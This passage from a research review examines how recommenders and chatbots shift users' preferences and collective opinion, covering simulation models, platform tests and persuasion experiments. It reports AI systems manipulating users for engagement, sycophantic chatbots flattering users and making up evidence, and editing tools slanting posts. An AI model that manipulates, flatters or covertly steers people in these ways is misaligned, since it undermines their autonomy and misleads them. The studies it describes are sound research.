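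Jiang and colleagues ran this model with one user and 100 items, shown five at a time for 5,000 steps. Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed its selection to five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed with it. The user's interests also drifted under the random recommender, but much more slowly. Adding a little random error to a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests sped up the drift, because the errors helped it find the items that would interest her most. Large errors slowed the drift. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no item had to be repeated indefinitely.

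These results depend on the assumption that clicking strengthens interest, but boredom, one of Trilling's self-correcting loops, weakens it. The condition for weak degeneracy is very easy to meet. Given unlimited time and a little randomness, even someone whose interests nearly always return to normal would meet it. Jiang and colleagues also modelled only one user, so their model leaves out opinions spreading from person to person.

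A different model leads to an awkward conclusion about user satisfaction. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1. Her liking for the item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After she sees the item, her preferences move to

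p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how impressionable she is. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. If η is 0.1 and her liking for an item starts at a lukewarm 0.1, showing her that one item 32 times raises it above 0.9. A recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by picking almost anything she mildly likes and repeating it.

Real tastes don't work quite like that, but the model shows why high ratings alone can't establish that a feed served the wants a person arrived with. Dean and Morgenstern therefore give the recommender the different goal of leaving her preferences roughly where they were. If the available items are varied enough, their algorithm does this by choosing a mix whose sideways pulls cancel out.

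Many commercial recommenders assume that preferences are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses how such software behaves when users' preferences drift towards whatever it shows them. Under some conditions it still learns their preferences correctly, but the more it repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarize users. This purely theoretical result fits the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, in which continuing to try alternatives also slowed the drift.

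### Penalties for induced shifts

Engineers could remove the incentive by penalizing the recommender for changing users. In the ten-round example, the partisan strategy raises the user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.9, a shift of 0.5. If the engineers subtract λ clicks per unit of shift, the strategy's score falls from 7.5 to 7.5 − 0.5λ, while the mainstream strategy still scores 5.0. The two are equal when λ is 5, and the mainstream strategy scores higher when λ is above 5. If λ were 4, the partisan strategy would still win by 5.5 to 5.0, and the user would change just as much as with no penalty.

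The result also depends on the baseline, as it did for Ana. The calculation above measures the shift from where the user started. Engineers could instead measure it from where a random feed would have taken her. If half of that feed's posts were partisan, she would end at about 0.84 on average. The partisan strategy leaves her 0.06 from that point and the mainstream strategy 0.44, so the penalty would be larger for the mainstream strategy, even though it leaves her where she started.

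In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before they launch it. A company would first train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under the new system. It would compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are prepared to trust. The paper's candidates for safe shifts are no change and the change that would occur under a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Finally, the company would train the recommender to choose items that suit the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with the random feed.

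The test used simulated users who partly adopt whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy, an idea from economics. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. Higher scores in the table are better.

| How well the chosen items suited | Short-sighted | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
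|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement (the first row) but produced a feed that the users' original selves would not have wanted. With the penalty, the total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Training maximised that same total, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the short-sighted recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight. A company that depends on advertising would probably not accept that drop voluntarily.

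They then checked whether the method works without direct knowledge of users' preferences, which no company has. A model trained on simulated histories of ten choices each estimated the unpenalised planning recommender's total at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, but still ranked the penalised version well ahead. An overestimate like this makes a manipulative system look safer than it is, and the behaviour of real people is harder to predict than that of users simulated with a few equations.

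The penalty also applies to welcome changes unless the designers have listed them as safe. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless systems, and they don't want recommenders to actively prevent users' preferences from changing. Asking users about their meta-preferences, or what they want their preferences to be, could help a company identify welcome changes.

### How far ahead deployed feeds look

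*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Pinterest, says that most large recommenders still learn from immediate reactions and that reinforcement learning at this scale is scarce. The researchers used reinforcement learning to build a recommender that plans further ahead, and tested it on a video platform with 40 million users. People watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds than with a recommender that considered only the next reaction. This suggests that planning ahead can substantially increase viewing on a real platform.

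But this system didn't plan very far ahead. Its discount factor was 0.75, which makes all future rewards together worth about four posts, and it didn't plan beyond the point when the user left the app. In the ten-round example, a factor of 0.75 is enough for the partisan strategy to win, but only because that user changes so fast. If each partisan post raised her click probability by less than about 0.03, the incentive to show them would disappear. Ben Ayed and colleagues leave planning across sessions to future work.

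Other companies look further ahead without using software that plans. They train an ordinary model to predict a future outcome. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain why Pinterest doesn't train directly on whether people come back. Returns are rare compared with clicks, they happen days later, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to them. Pinterest instead rewards behaviour that it can observe soon after a recommendation and that tends to precede a return, such as saving a post or exploring related ones in depth. The gains were mostly below half a percent, and the reward for deeper sessions increased weekly users by 0.1%.

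The targets at other companies vary in how far ahead they look:

- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest test, with about 12 million users in each group, that rewarded return visits to saved posts within one and seven days. Clicks on those return visits rose by about 1%.
- *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a test at Spotify in which the standard recommender already scored new discoveries by the long-term listening likely to follow.
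- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) covers Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, which used reinforcement learning to increase the long-run value of the tie between viewers and creators. Weekly retention on its short-video feed rose by 0.021%.

A target of this kind can create the same incentive as planning. A post that gets credit for what the user does over the following week also gets credit for any change in her that increases her activity that week. Pinterest has made one such change, the development of new interests, a goal. It doubles a post's training weight when a user engages with it and the post is unlike anything in her established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. However, Wang and colleagues measured behavior, which can't distinguish a new interest from an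 old one that the feed had only just detected.

These company tests establish that some deployed feeds optimise for behaviour hours or days later, so the incentive to shift users' preferences is probably present. But a recommender that simply matched people with better posts could also have produced the gains, so none of the tests establishes that a feed has shifted preferences.

The closest recent evidence on this feedback loop from real users is in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary platform campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and gave some categories more space in their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, although nobody had designed the recommender to prolong the campaign's effects. The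 experiment suggests that a brief campaign can have lasting effects because the recommender learns from users' responses, but the campaign may have uncovered existing tastes as well as creating new ones.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), itself a simulation study, notes that simulations depend on what their authors assume about users, while experiments on live platforms are limited by company rules and short observation periods. Pinterest's researchers could have run a more direct test with existing technology, since they already had one group with a recommender that planned and another with one that didn't. Surveying both groups about what they wanted, before the test and some months into it, would have shown whether the planning changed their preferences as well as their viewing.

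## Mathematical models of AI and collective opinion

The models in the previous section follow one user at a time, so they leave out how her opinions affect her friends. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how opinions spread using equations in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of the people around them. Two recent models add AI to these equations. In one, a language model edits the posts people write to each other. In the other, a chatbot learns from its users' beliefs and passes them back as advice.

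### What editing does to a post

LinkedIn offered to rewrite its users' posts for more than two years before dropping the feature in 2026. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools change what people say. They gave nine language models tweets and short arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, and told the models to improve each tweet, or turn each argument into a post, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored the stance of every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

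The models shifted the stance of posts on most topics, usually in the same direction as each other. Posts became more favourable to gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and less favourable to atheism and the death penalty. In one tweet, a Hillary Clinton supporter asked her to stop emailing and give them some space. In the edited version, the supporter couldn't wait to vote for her, and the stance score rose from 0.72 to 0.98.

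The slant isn't simply left-wing, since Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, made tweets more favourable to both Clinton and Donald Trump, perhaps because polishing a post tends to make it more upbeat. The models' stated opinions also didn't reliably predict their edits. When asked directly, the models produced favourable statements about atheism, but their edits tended to move posts against it.

These results leave out edits that reversed the writer's position, because few people would post them. Such reversals were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of the anti-feminist tweets into pro-feminist ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, did so with 19%. Some reversals seem to come from missed sarcasm. A tweet that mocked alarm about cracking ice, with the hashtag "climatechangehoax", became a sincere call for climate action. The scoring software misjudges about 13%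 of tweets overall and 18% of those on feminism, so these rates are approximate.

### How a small slant can grow

To work out what such edits could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. Each person's next opinion is a mixture of the opinion she started with and what she reads from others:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and λᵢ is her stubbornness, the weight she always gives to her original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and yⱼ is j's opinion as it appears after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version, the edit is

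y = mx + (1 − m)ν

The neutral point, ν, is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. Each edit moves a post with any other opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way to ν, so if m is 0.8, the post moves a fifth of the way.

Suppose residents' average opinion of a parking charge is 0.45, slightly against, and they all use an editing tool with a neutral point of 0.7. The tool's one-off bias is the average change it makes to posts that express people's original opinions, which is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion after one round is

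0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.485

The residents' next posts start from this higher average, and the tool pulls those up too. The average rises to 0.505, then 0.516, and levels off at about 0.53. The lasting shift is therefore about 0.08, more than the 0.05 the tool adds to a single set of posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the lasting shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

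(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example this is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. The table keeps m at 0.8 and changes only stubbornness.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Lasting shift from a one-off bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means that stubbornness (λ) must be below about 0.44. Above that, people's attachment to their original opinions shrinks the bias. Experiments with people support the basic model of social influence, but Tsirtsis and colleagues chose their values of λ instead of measuring them. Stubbornness probably also differs between topics, since people may change their opinions about parking more easily than about abortion.

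The formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn, every post goes through the AI, the edit follows the straight-line rule above, and everyone's opinion carries the same total weight with other people. The last condition is met among friends who influence each other equally, but not on a platform where one account has a million followers.

Even under these conditions, the residents' average would drift back to 0.45 if they stopped using the tool, because their original opinions never lose their weight. Rival tools could also cancel each other out. If half the residents used a tool with a neutral point of 0.7 and the other half used an equally strong one with a neutral point of 0.2, the average would stay at 0.45. But the nine models in the editing test mostly leaned the same way, so switching between them would offer little protection.

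An average above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the charge would win a referendum. A resident who moves from 0.30 to 0.38 raises the average but still votes no. The effect on a vote depends on how many people start just below 0.5.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped most of these conditions and simulated the spread of opinions on real follower networks. The largest part of this work used a Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts and 1.8 million connections. They gave the accounts invented opinions and varying stubbornness, and had only some of them use the AI. They modeled the AI's edits using their measurements from Gemma instead of a straight line.

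The average opinion again moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and it moved further when more accounts used the AI or when people were less stubborn. With 60% of accounts using it, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, which can still be a small shift if the bias is small. In the simple formula, a factor that high would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give up their original views very easily.

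The shift was largest when the population began almost evenly split and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side. A small change in opinion is also most likely to change a decision when a contest is close.

Fixed stubbornness is one of the less realistic assumptions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues tried letting people become less stubborn as their friends' posts moved away from their original opinions. This made the shift towards the AI's bias smaller. Letting people use the AI less as their opinions became stronger made the shift larger. The shift in the main simulations could therefore be too large or too small.

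A bigger weakness is that the simulated users of the AI accept every edit to every post, and their readers take the edited text as the writer's real opinion. Experiments on AI-assisted writing can test whether people accept slanted edits and whether their own views then change. No one has yet measured the amplification on a real platform.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

A platform can also change how people read each other's posts. X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts its chatbot, Grok, for context, and the company has published the instructions Grok receives. Tsirtsis and colleagues used these instructions to query Grok five times about each of 78 posts on abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each response contained three short claims, for a total of 1,170. The researchers then used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify each claim's stance.

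When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from the third, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves.) Including this guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and the bias that remained without it was not statistically significant.

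The second test is more convincing than the first because it used the same posts with and without the guideline. Pro-life and pro-choice posts may call for different kinds of context, which could explain part of the original gap. The second test still covers only one topic and posts from 2016. It measures what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe, and a claim that supports a post can still be true.

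Grok's context leaned pro-life, while most of the editing models moved posts in favour of abortion, so the slant can go either way. Gemma's slant on abortion weakened and eventually reversed as Tsirtsis and colleagues told it to hold more conservative views. A platform could therefore change the neutral point for all its users by rewording an instruction that few of them will read. The main European laws on AI and platforms don't directly address this kind of influence, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026).

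### The lock-in hypothesis

Tsirtsis and colleagues treat the AI as fixed, so it influences people but never learns from them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the complete feedback loop between a chatbot and its users. They argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that are hard to change even with new evidence.

People can become overconfident when a chatbot leads them to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose 100 residents each spend ten days counting cars to find out whether a trial parking charge has reduced traffic. Each tells a chatbot what she found, and the chatbot gives everyone the combined result. At first this helps, because each resident learns from the other 99. But the combined result also includes her own count, which she mistakes for independent confirmation. She becomes more confident and tells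 the chatbot so. The chatbot treats her added confidence as new evidence and passes it on to the other residents, who make the same mistake.

Whether these echoes fade or grow depends on trust, which Qiu and colleagues write as λ. (In the previous model, λ was stubbornness, an unrelated quantity.) Here λ₁ is how heavily the chatbot weighs each user's evidence, and λ₂ is how heavily each user weighs the chatbot's. There are N − 1 users and one chatbot.

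If both kinds of trust are 0.1, the chatbot counts each resident's ten days as one day, which gives it 100 days of evidence in total. Each resident then counts those 100 days as ten, so she gets back as much evidence as she put in. In general, one trip around the loop multiplies the evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

The threshold is 1. The echoes fade below it, and new observations eventually correct any early mistakes. If the threshold is exceeded, the echoes grow exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the real traffic counts soon make up a tiny share of what people think they know, and errors in the earliest counts become permanent. With both kinds of trust at 0.11, for example, ten days of evidence return as 12.1 days, then as 14.6.

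Qiu and colleagues simulated this model 15 times at each of three settings. When the product was 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At exactly 1 it still moved towards the truth, but people became overconfident. At 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

A belief counts as "false" here if it is at all inaccurate. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the error never disappears, but not that it is large. If the first 100 traffic counts are nearly right on average, the town could lock in a belief that is also nearly right. The danger is greater if the early evidence is poor or if the truth later changes, as it would if a new bypass diverted traffic from the town.

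Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a fairly weak condition, since with 100 users both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1, and with more users they could be lower. This assumes that the chatbot becomes more confident with every user it learns from. If it averaged the users' evidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. They recognise that trust may fall as groups grow, as a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

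### Whether lock-in is inevitable

Residents in this model never realise that the chatbot is repeating their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to cases where residents' trust in the chatbot changes slowly, but only if trust stays high enough for the feedback to keep growing. A resident who noticed the repetition could trust the chatbot less, which would weaken the feedback loop.

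Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied a similar kind of awareness with one simulated user and one chatbot. The user starts out unsure whether a claim is true and updates her belief with perfect logic after each reply. Some of the replies are sycophantic, chosen to support whatever opinion she has just expressed. Over 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, she almost never became 99% sure of something false. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could make up evidence, this happened about half the time.

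Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot might flatter her and let her estimate how often it did so. She was misled less often but was still vulnerable, even when the chatbot could report only true facts. They compare this to a prosecutor who can win more convictions by choosing which evidence to present, even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

The comparison with lock-in is imperfect, because knowing that a chatbot flatters you is different from knowing that it has learned from you. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that informed users would be safe from lock-in.

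A third model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for optimism. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, and ideally everyone ends up believing the plain average of all of it. Even without AI, people miss this target if they listen mainly to their own group. Suppose two-thirds of a town belongs to a majority group, and residents are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone outside it. The model's formula then gives the majority's evidence 78% of the influence on the town's final belief, instead of its fair share of 67%.

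An AI that gave extra weight to the minority's evidence could correct this imbalance, but its designers would rarely know exactly how divided the town was or how much each group relied on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any weighting would improve outcomes across a range of possible towns. Some weightings do if the AI updates slowly enough, but almost none do if it updates too quickly, because it then keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced.

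This doesn't prove that fast retraining always does harm, since it can still help in a particular town. Nor can a company use the result to decide how often to retrain, because a round in the model has no fixed length in days or months. Favouring the minority, even with good intentions, doesn't always help either. When people rely only lightly on the AI, it improves the town's beliefs at moderate levels of division, but makes them worse if the groups are either well mixed or almost completely separate.

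In this model, several specialised AIs worked better than a single general one. If each AI learned about one topic from the people with first-hand knowledge of it, beliefs improved on every topic, even with fast updating. That result depends partly on the assumption that each AI has the most influence over those same people.

The AI in this model averages beliefs and doesn't become more confident as those beliefs circulate, so evidence can't multiply the way Qiu and colleagues describe. Lock-in therefore looks like a risk of particular designs rather than an unavoidable result of letting chatbots learn from their users.

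### Looking for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose opinion was based on the group's beliefs. On the Ginsburg question, they began on both sides, but after 200 rounds nearly all were near 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group finished near one end of the scale.

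The instructions probably caused some of the agreement in the simulation. They described the authority to the characters as an expert, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, required an unambiguous stance, and banned the phrase "it's a complex issue". The authority also had to choose one of the group's existing beliefs. Real people can be undecided, and they can learn things from outside the loop. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement when participants are this compliant, but it gives little indication of how often the loop would do so among people.

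To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a separate website over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

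If chatbots narrow what people think about, diversity should fall over time. If retraining on human data contributes to this narrowing, diversity should also fall faster once a new version comes out. The table gives the results for the main measure.

| Test | Diversity of moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over time | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations over time | Rose |
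| Trend after the one GPT-4 update tested | Turned downward |
| Trend after both GPT-3.5 Turbo updates | Turned downward |
| Heavy users after updates, compared with their own earlier messages | Fell, but not statistically significantly |

The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 Turbo users is hard to reconcile with simple lock-in. But diversity in that group fell when Qiu and colleagues counted concepts of every kind, so the result depends on which concepts they include. They suggest that people may have found more uses for the chatbot over time, which would offset any narrowing. People may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues don't think this fully explains the gap on moral and political subjects.

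The changes at the updates are stronger evidence, because most other influences on what people discuss don't shift suddenly on the day of an update. The evidence is less clear for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, where one alternative measure suggested an increase and two others showed no significant fall. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity dropped.

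WildChat also records what people asked about, not what they believed. Users can disagree about the same few political subjects, and a population that agrees on everything can still discuss many subjects. A new chatbot version brings many changes besides newer training data. If an update makes a chatbot better at writing essays, people may use it more for essays and less for everything else, and diversity would fall even if the chatbot had learned nothing from its users' opinions.

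## Experiments with chatbots and writing assistants

Unlike the WildChat records, an experiment can show whether a chatbot changed people's minds, because researchers randomly assign people to different systems and compare their views afterwards. But most of these experiments last only minutes and use paid participants. Most also test only how the AI influences people, which is half of the feedback loop.

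### A bias that passed through an AI

The experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) cover more of the feedback loop. Fifty people viewed sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time, a small bias that is common when people see emotional images only briefly.

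Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The same program was 96% accurate when they trained it on the correct answers. The participants' answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased, and a program that can't find much of a pattern in its training data can improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. If the answers were random and 53% of them were "sad", a program that chose "sad" at random 53% of the time would match about 50% of them, but one that always chose "sad" would match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers in this proportion, it classified every set as sad.

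Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets each. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answers. These were "sad" 50% of the time before people worked with the AI, and 61% of the time by the last block. The participants had picked up the AI's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer.

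To see whether this required an AI, Glickman and Sharot ran a second chain with people in place of the program. They also ran two versions with false labels.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers of "sad", first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
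| Another person | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Another person | Another person | 11% | No significant change |

People were much more willing to defer to an answer if they thought it came from an AI. But the label alone doesn't explain why their bias grew, because the bias grew most when the answers labelled as an AI's actually came from one, and that AI was more biased than the people.

Glickman and Sharot stopped after one pass through the loop and didn't retrain the program on the second group's answers. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the bias would level off or keep growing, as errors do above the threshold in the model by Qiu and colleagues. The participants also had no reason to care about the faces, so they had almost no stubbornness, in the terms of the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Most people are more attached to their views on abortion. On the other hand,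 answers to political questions are often inconsistent, and the program exaggerated most when answers were inconsistent.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equal. So algorithms can correct people as well as mislead them, but people are not good at telling which has happened.

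Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results were White men. One hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, both before and after seeing the generated pictures. They picked the White man 32% of the time before and more often afterwards. Seeing abstract patterns had no such effect. This task is closer to politics than guessing at dots because it involves a belief about who holds well-paid jobs.

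### Writing assistants with opinions

Experiments on writing assistants test whether people accept slanted text, as Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed, and whether they come to believe it.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reported that writers with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to give that opinion as their own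 in a survey afterwards.

People who have just written an argument may repeat it in a survey to be consistent, and many people have no firm view about social media. A team led by Williams-Ceci addressed both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026. In the second, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Their attitudes moved towards the AI writing assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes also moved when the analysis included people who had accepted no suggestions, so merely seeing the suggestions may be enough.

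Biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes more than the same kind of argument shown as fixed text, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. One possible reason is that a suggestion appears while the writer is still deciding what to say, and she may use it to finish her own thought.

Few participants thought that the assistant was biased or that their views had changed. The researchers warned some people in advance that the assistant would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This influence meets most of Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, but it also worked on people who had been warned, from whom it was no longer entirely hidden.

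These assistants were more slanted than most products would be. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people form ideas while using one, calls such an assistant an "analytic extreme". It notes that most autocomplete software is supposed to avoid openly political content, but that any assistant must still suggest some examples and arguments rather than others. The slants that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured in ordinary editing tools were smaller and less deliberate. Nobody has shown that these smaller slants would change a writer's views by close to half a point, or that the change in these experiments lasted beyond the day.

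### Chatbots that agree

A slanted writing assistant pushes all its users toward the same view, while a sycophantic chatbot pushes each user further toward the view they already favor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about this second effect, belief reinforcement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal disputes with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and then read either a response that took their side or one that matched most people's judgement. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were in the right, by about 62% in the reading experiment and 25% in the chatbot experiment, and were less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers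 also checked that the flattery was realistic, and found that their chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

These were quarrels between people who know each other, so they are only indirect evidence about politics. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes more generally and reported that sycophantic AI made people more extreme in their attitudes and overconfident. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite that work as a reason to be careful about using chatbots in public deliberation. More extreme attitudes and overconfidence could still leave every vote in a referendum the same, as with a feed that only hardens residents' views.

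A chatbot can make people overconfident without flattering them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers using examples from a chatbot. A chatbot that chose examples to fit a user's current guess would never show her that the guess was wrong. An unmodified chatbot was indistinguishable from one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Users' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect that varied widely between people. Another group saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, including some that contradicted their guesses, which gave them a chance to notice their mistakes.

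Sycophancy comes closer to a true feedback loop than writing assistance does, because users' reactions can feed back into training. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering answers increased people's trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. The experiments didn't train a new model on these preferences, so they didn't test the last step of the loop.

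A faster loop can also form within a single conversation. *Technological folie à deux* simulated one using a language model to play a user prone to confirmation bias. The user complains that her team didn't invite her to lunch and asks whether they are excluding her. Over the following exchanges, both the user and the chatbot expressed more paranoia. Because the user was simulated, this shows how such a spiral could work but not how often people enter one.

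### Chatbots told to persuade

The experiments on political persuasion are much larger. Researchers choose a position, tell a chatbot to argue for it, and measure how much people's opinions change.

In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said whether they preferred Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a randomly assigned chatbot that argued for one of the two (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Participants knew they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this shift at roughly four times the average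 effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

Reports differ on how far Harris supporters moved towards Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* gives a little over two points, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives almost four. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. All these figures measure how far people's views moved, not the percentage of voters who changed sides.

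The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), was published in Science and involved nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues in Britain. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 52%. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

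A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. Participants exchanged text messages about a British policy for around 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and champion debaters who chose the issues and prepared for them. The best performers could win £1,000. The table gives the average shift on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

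| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
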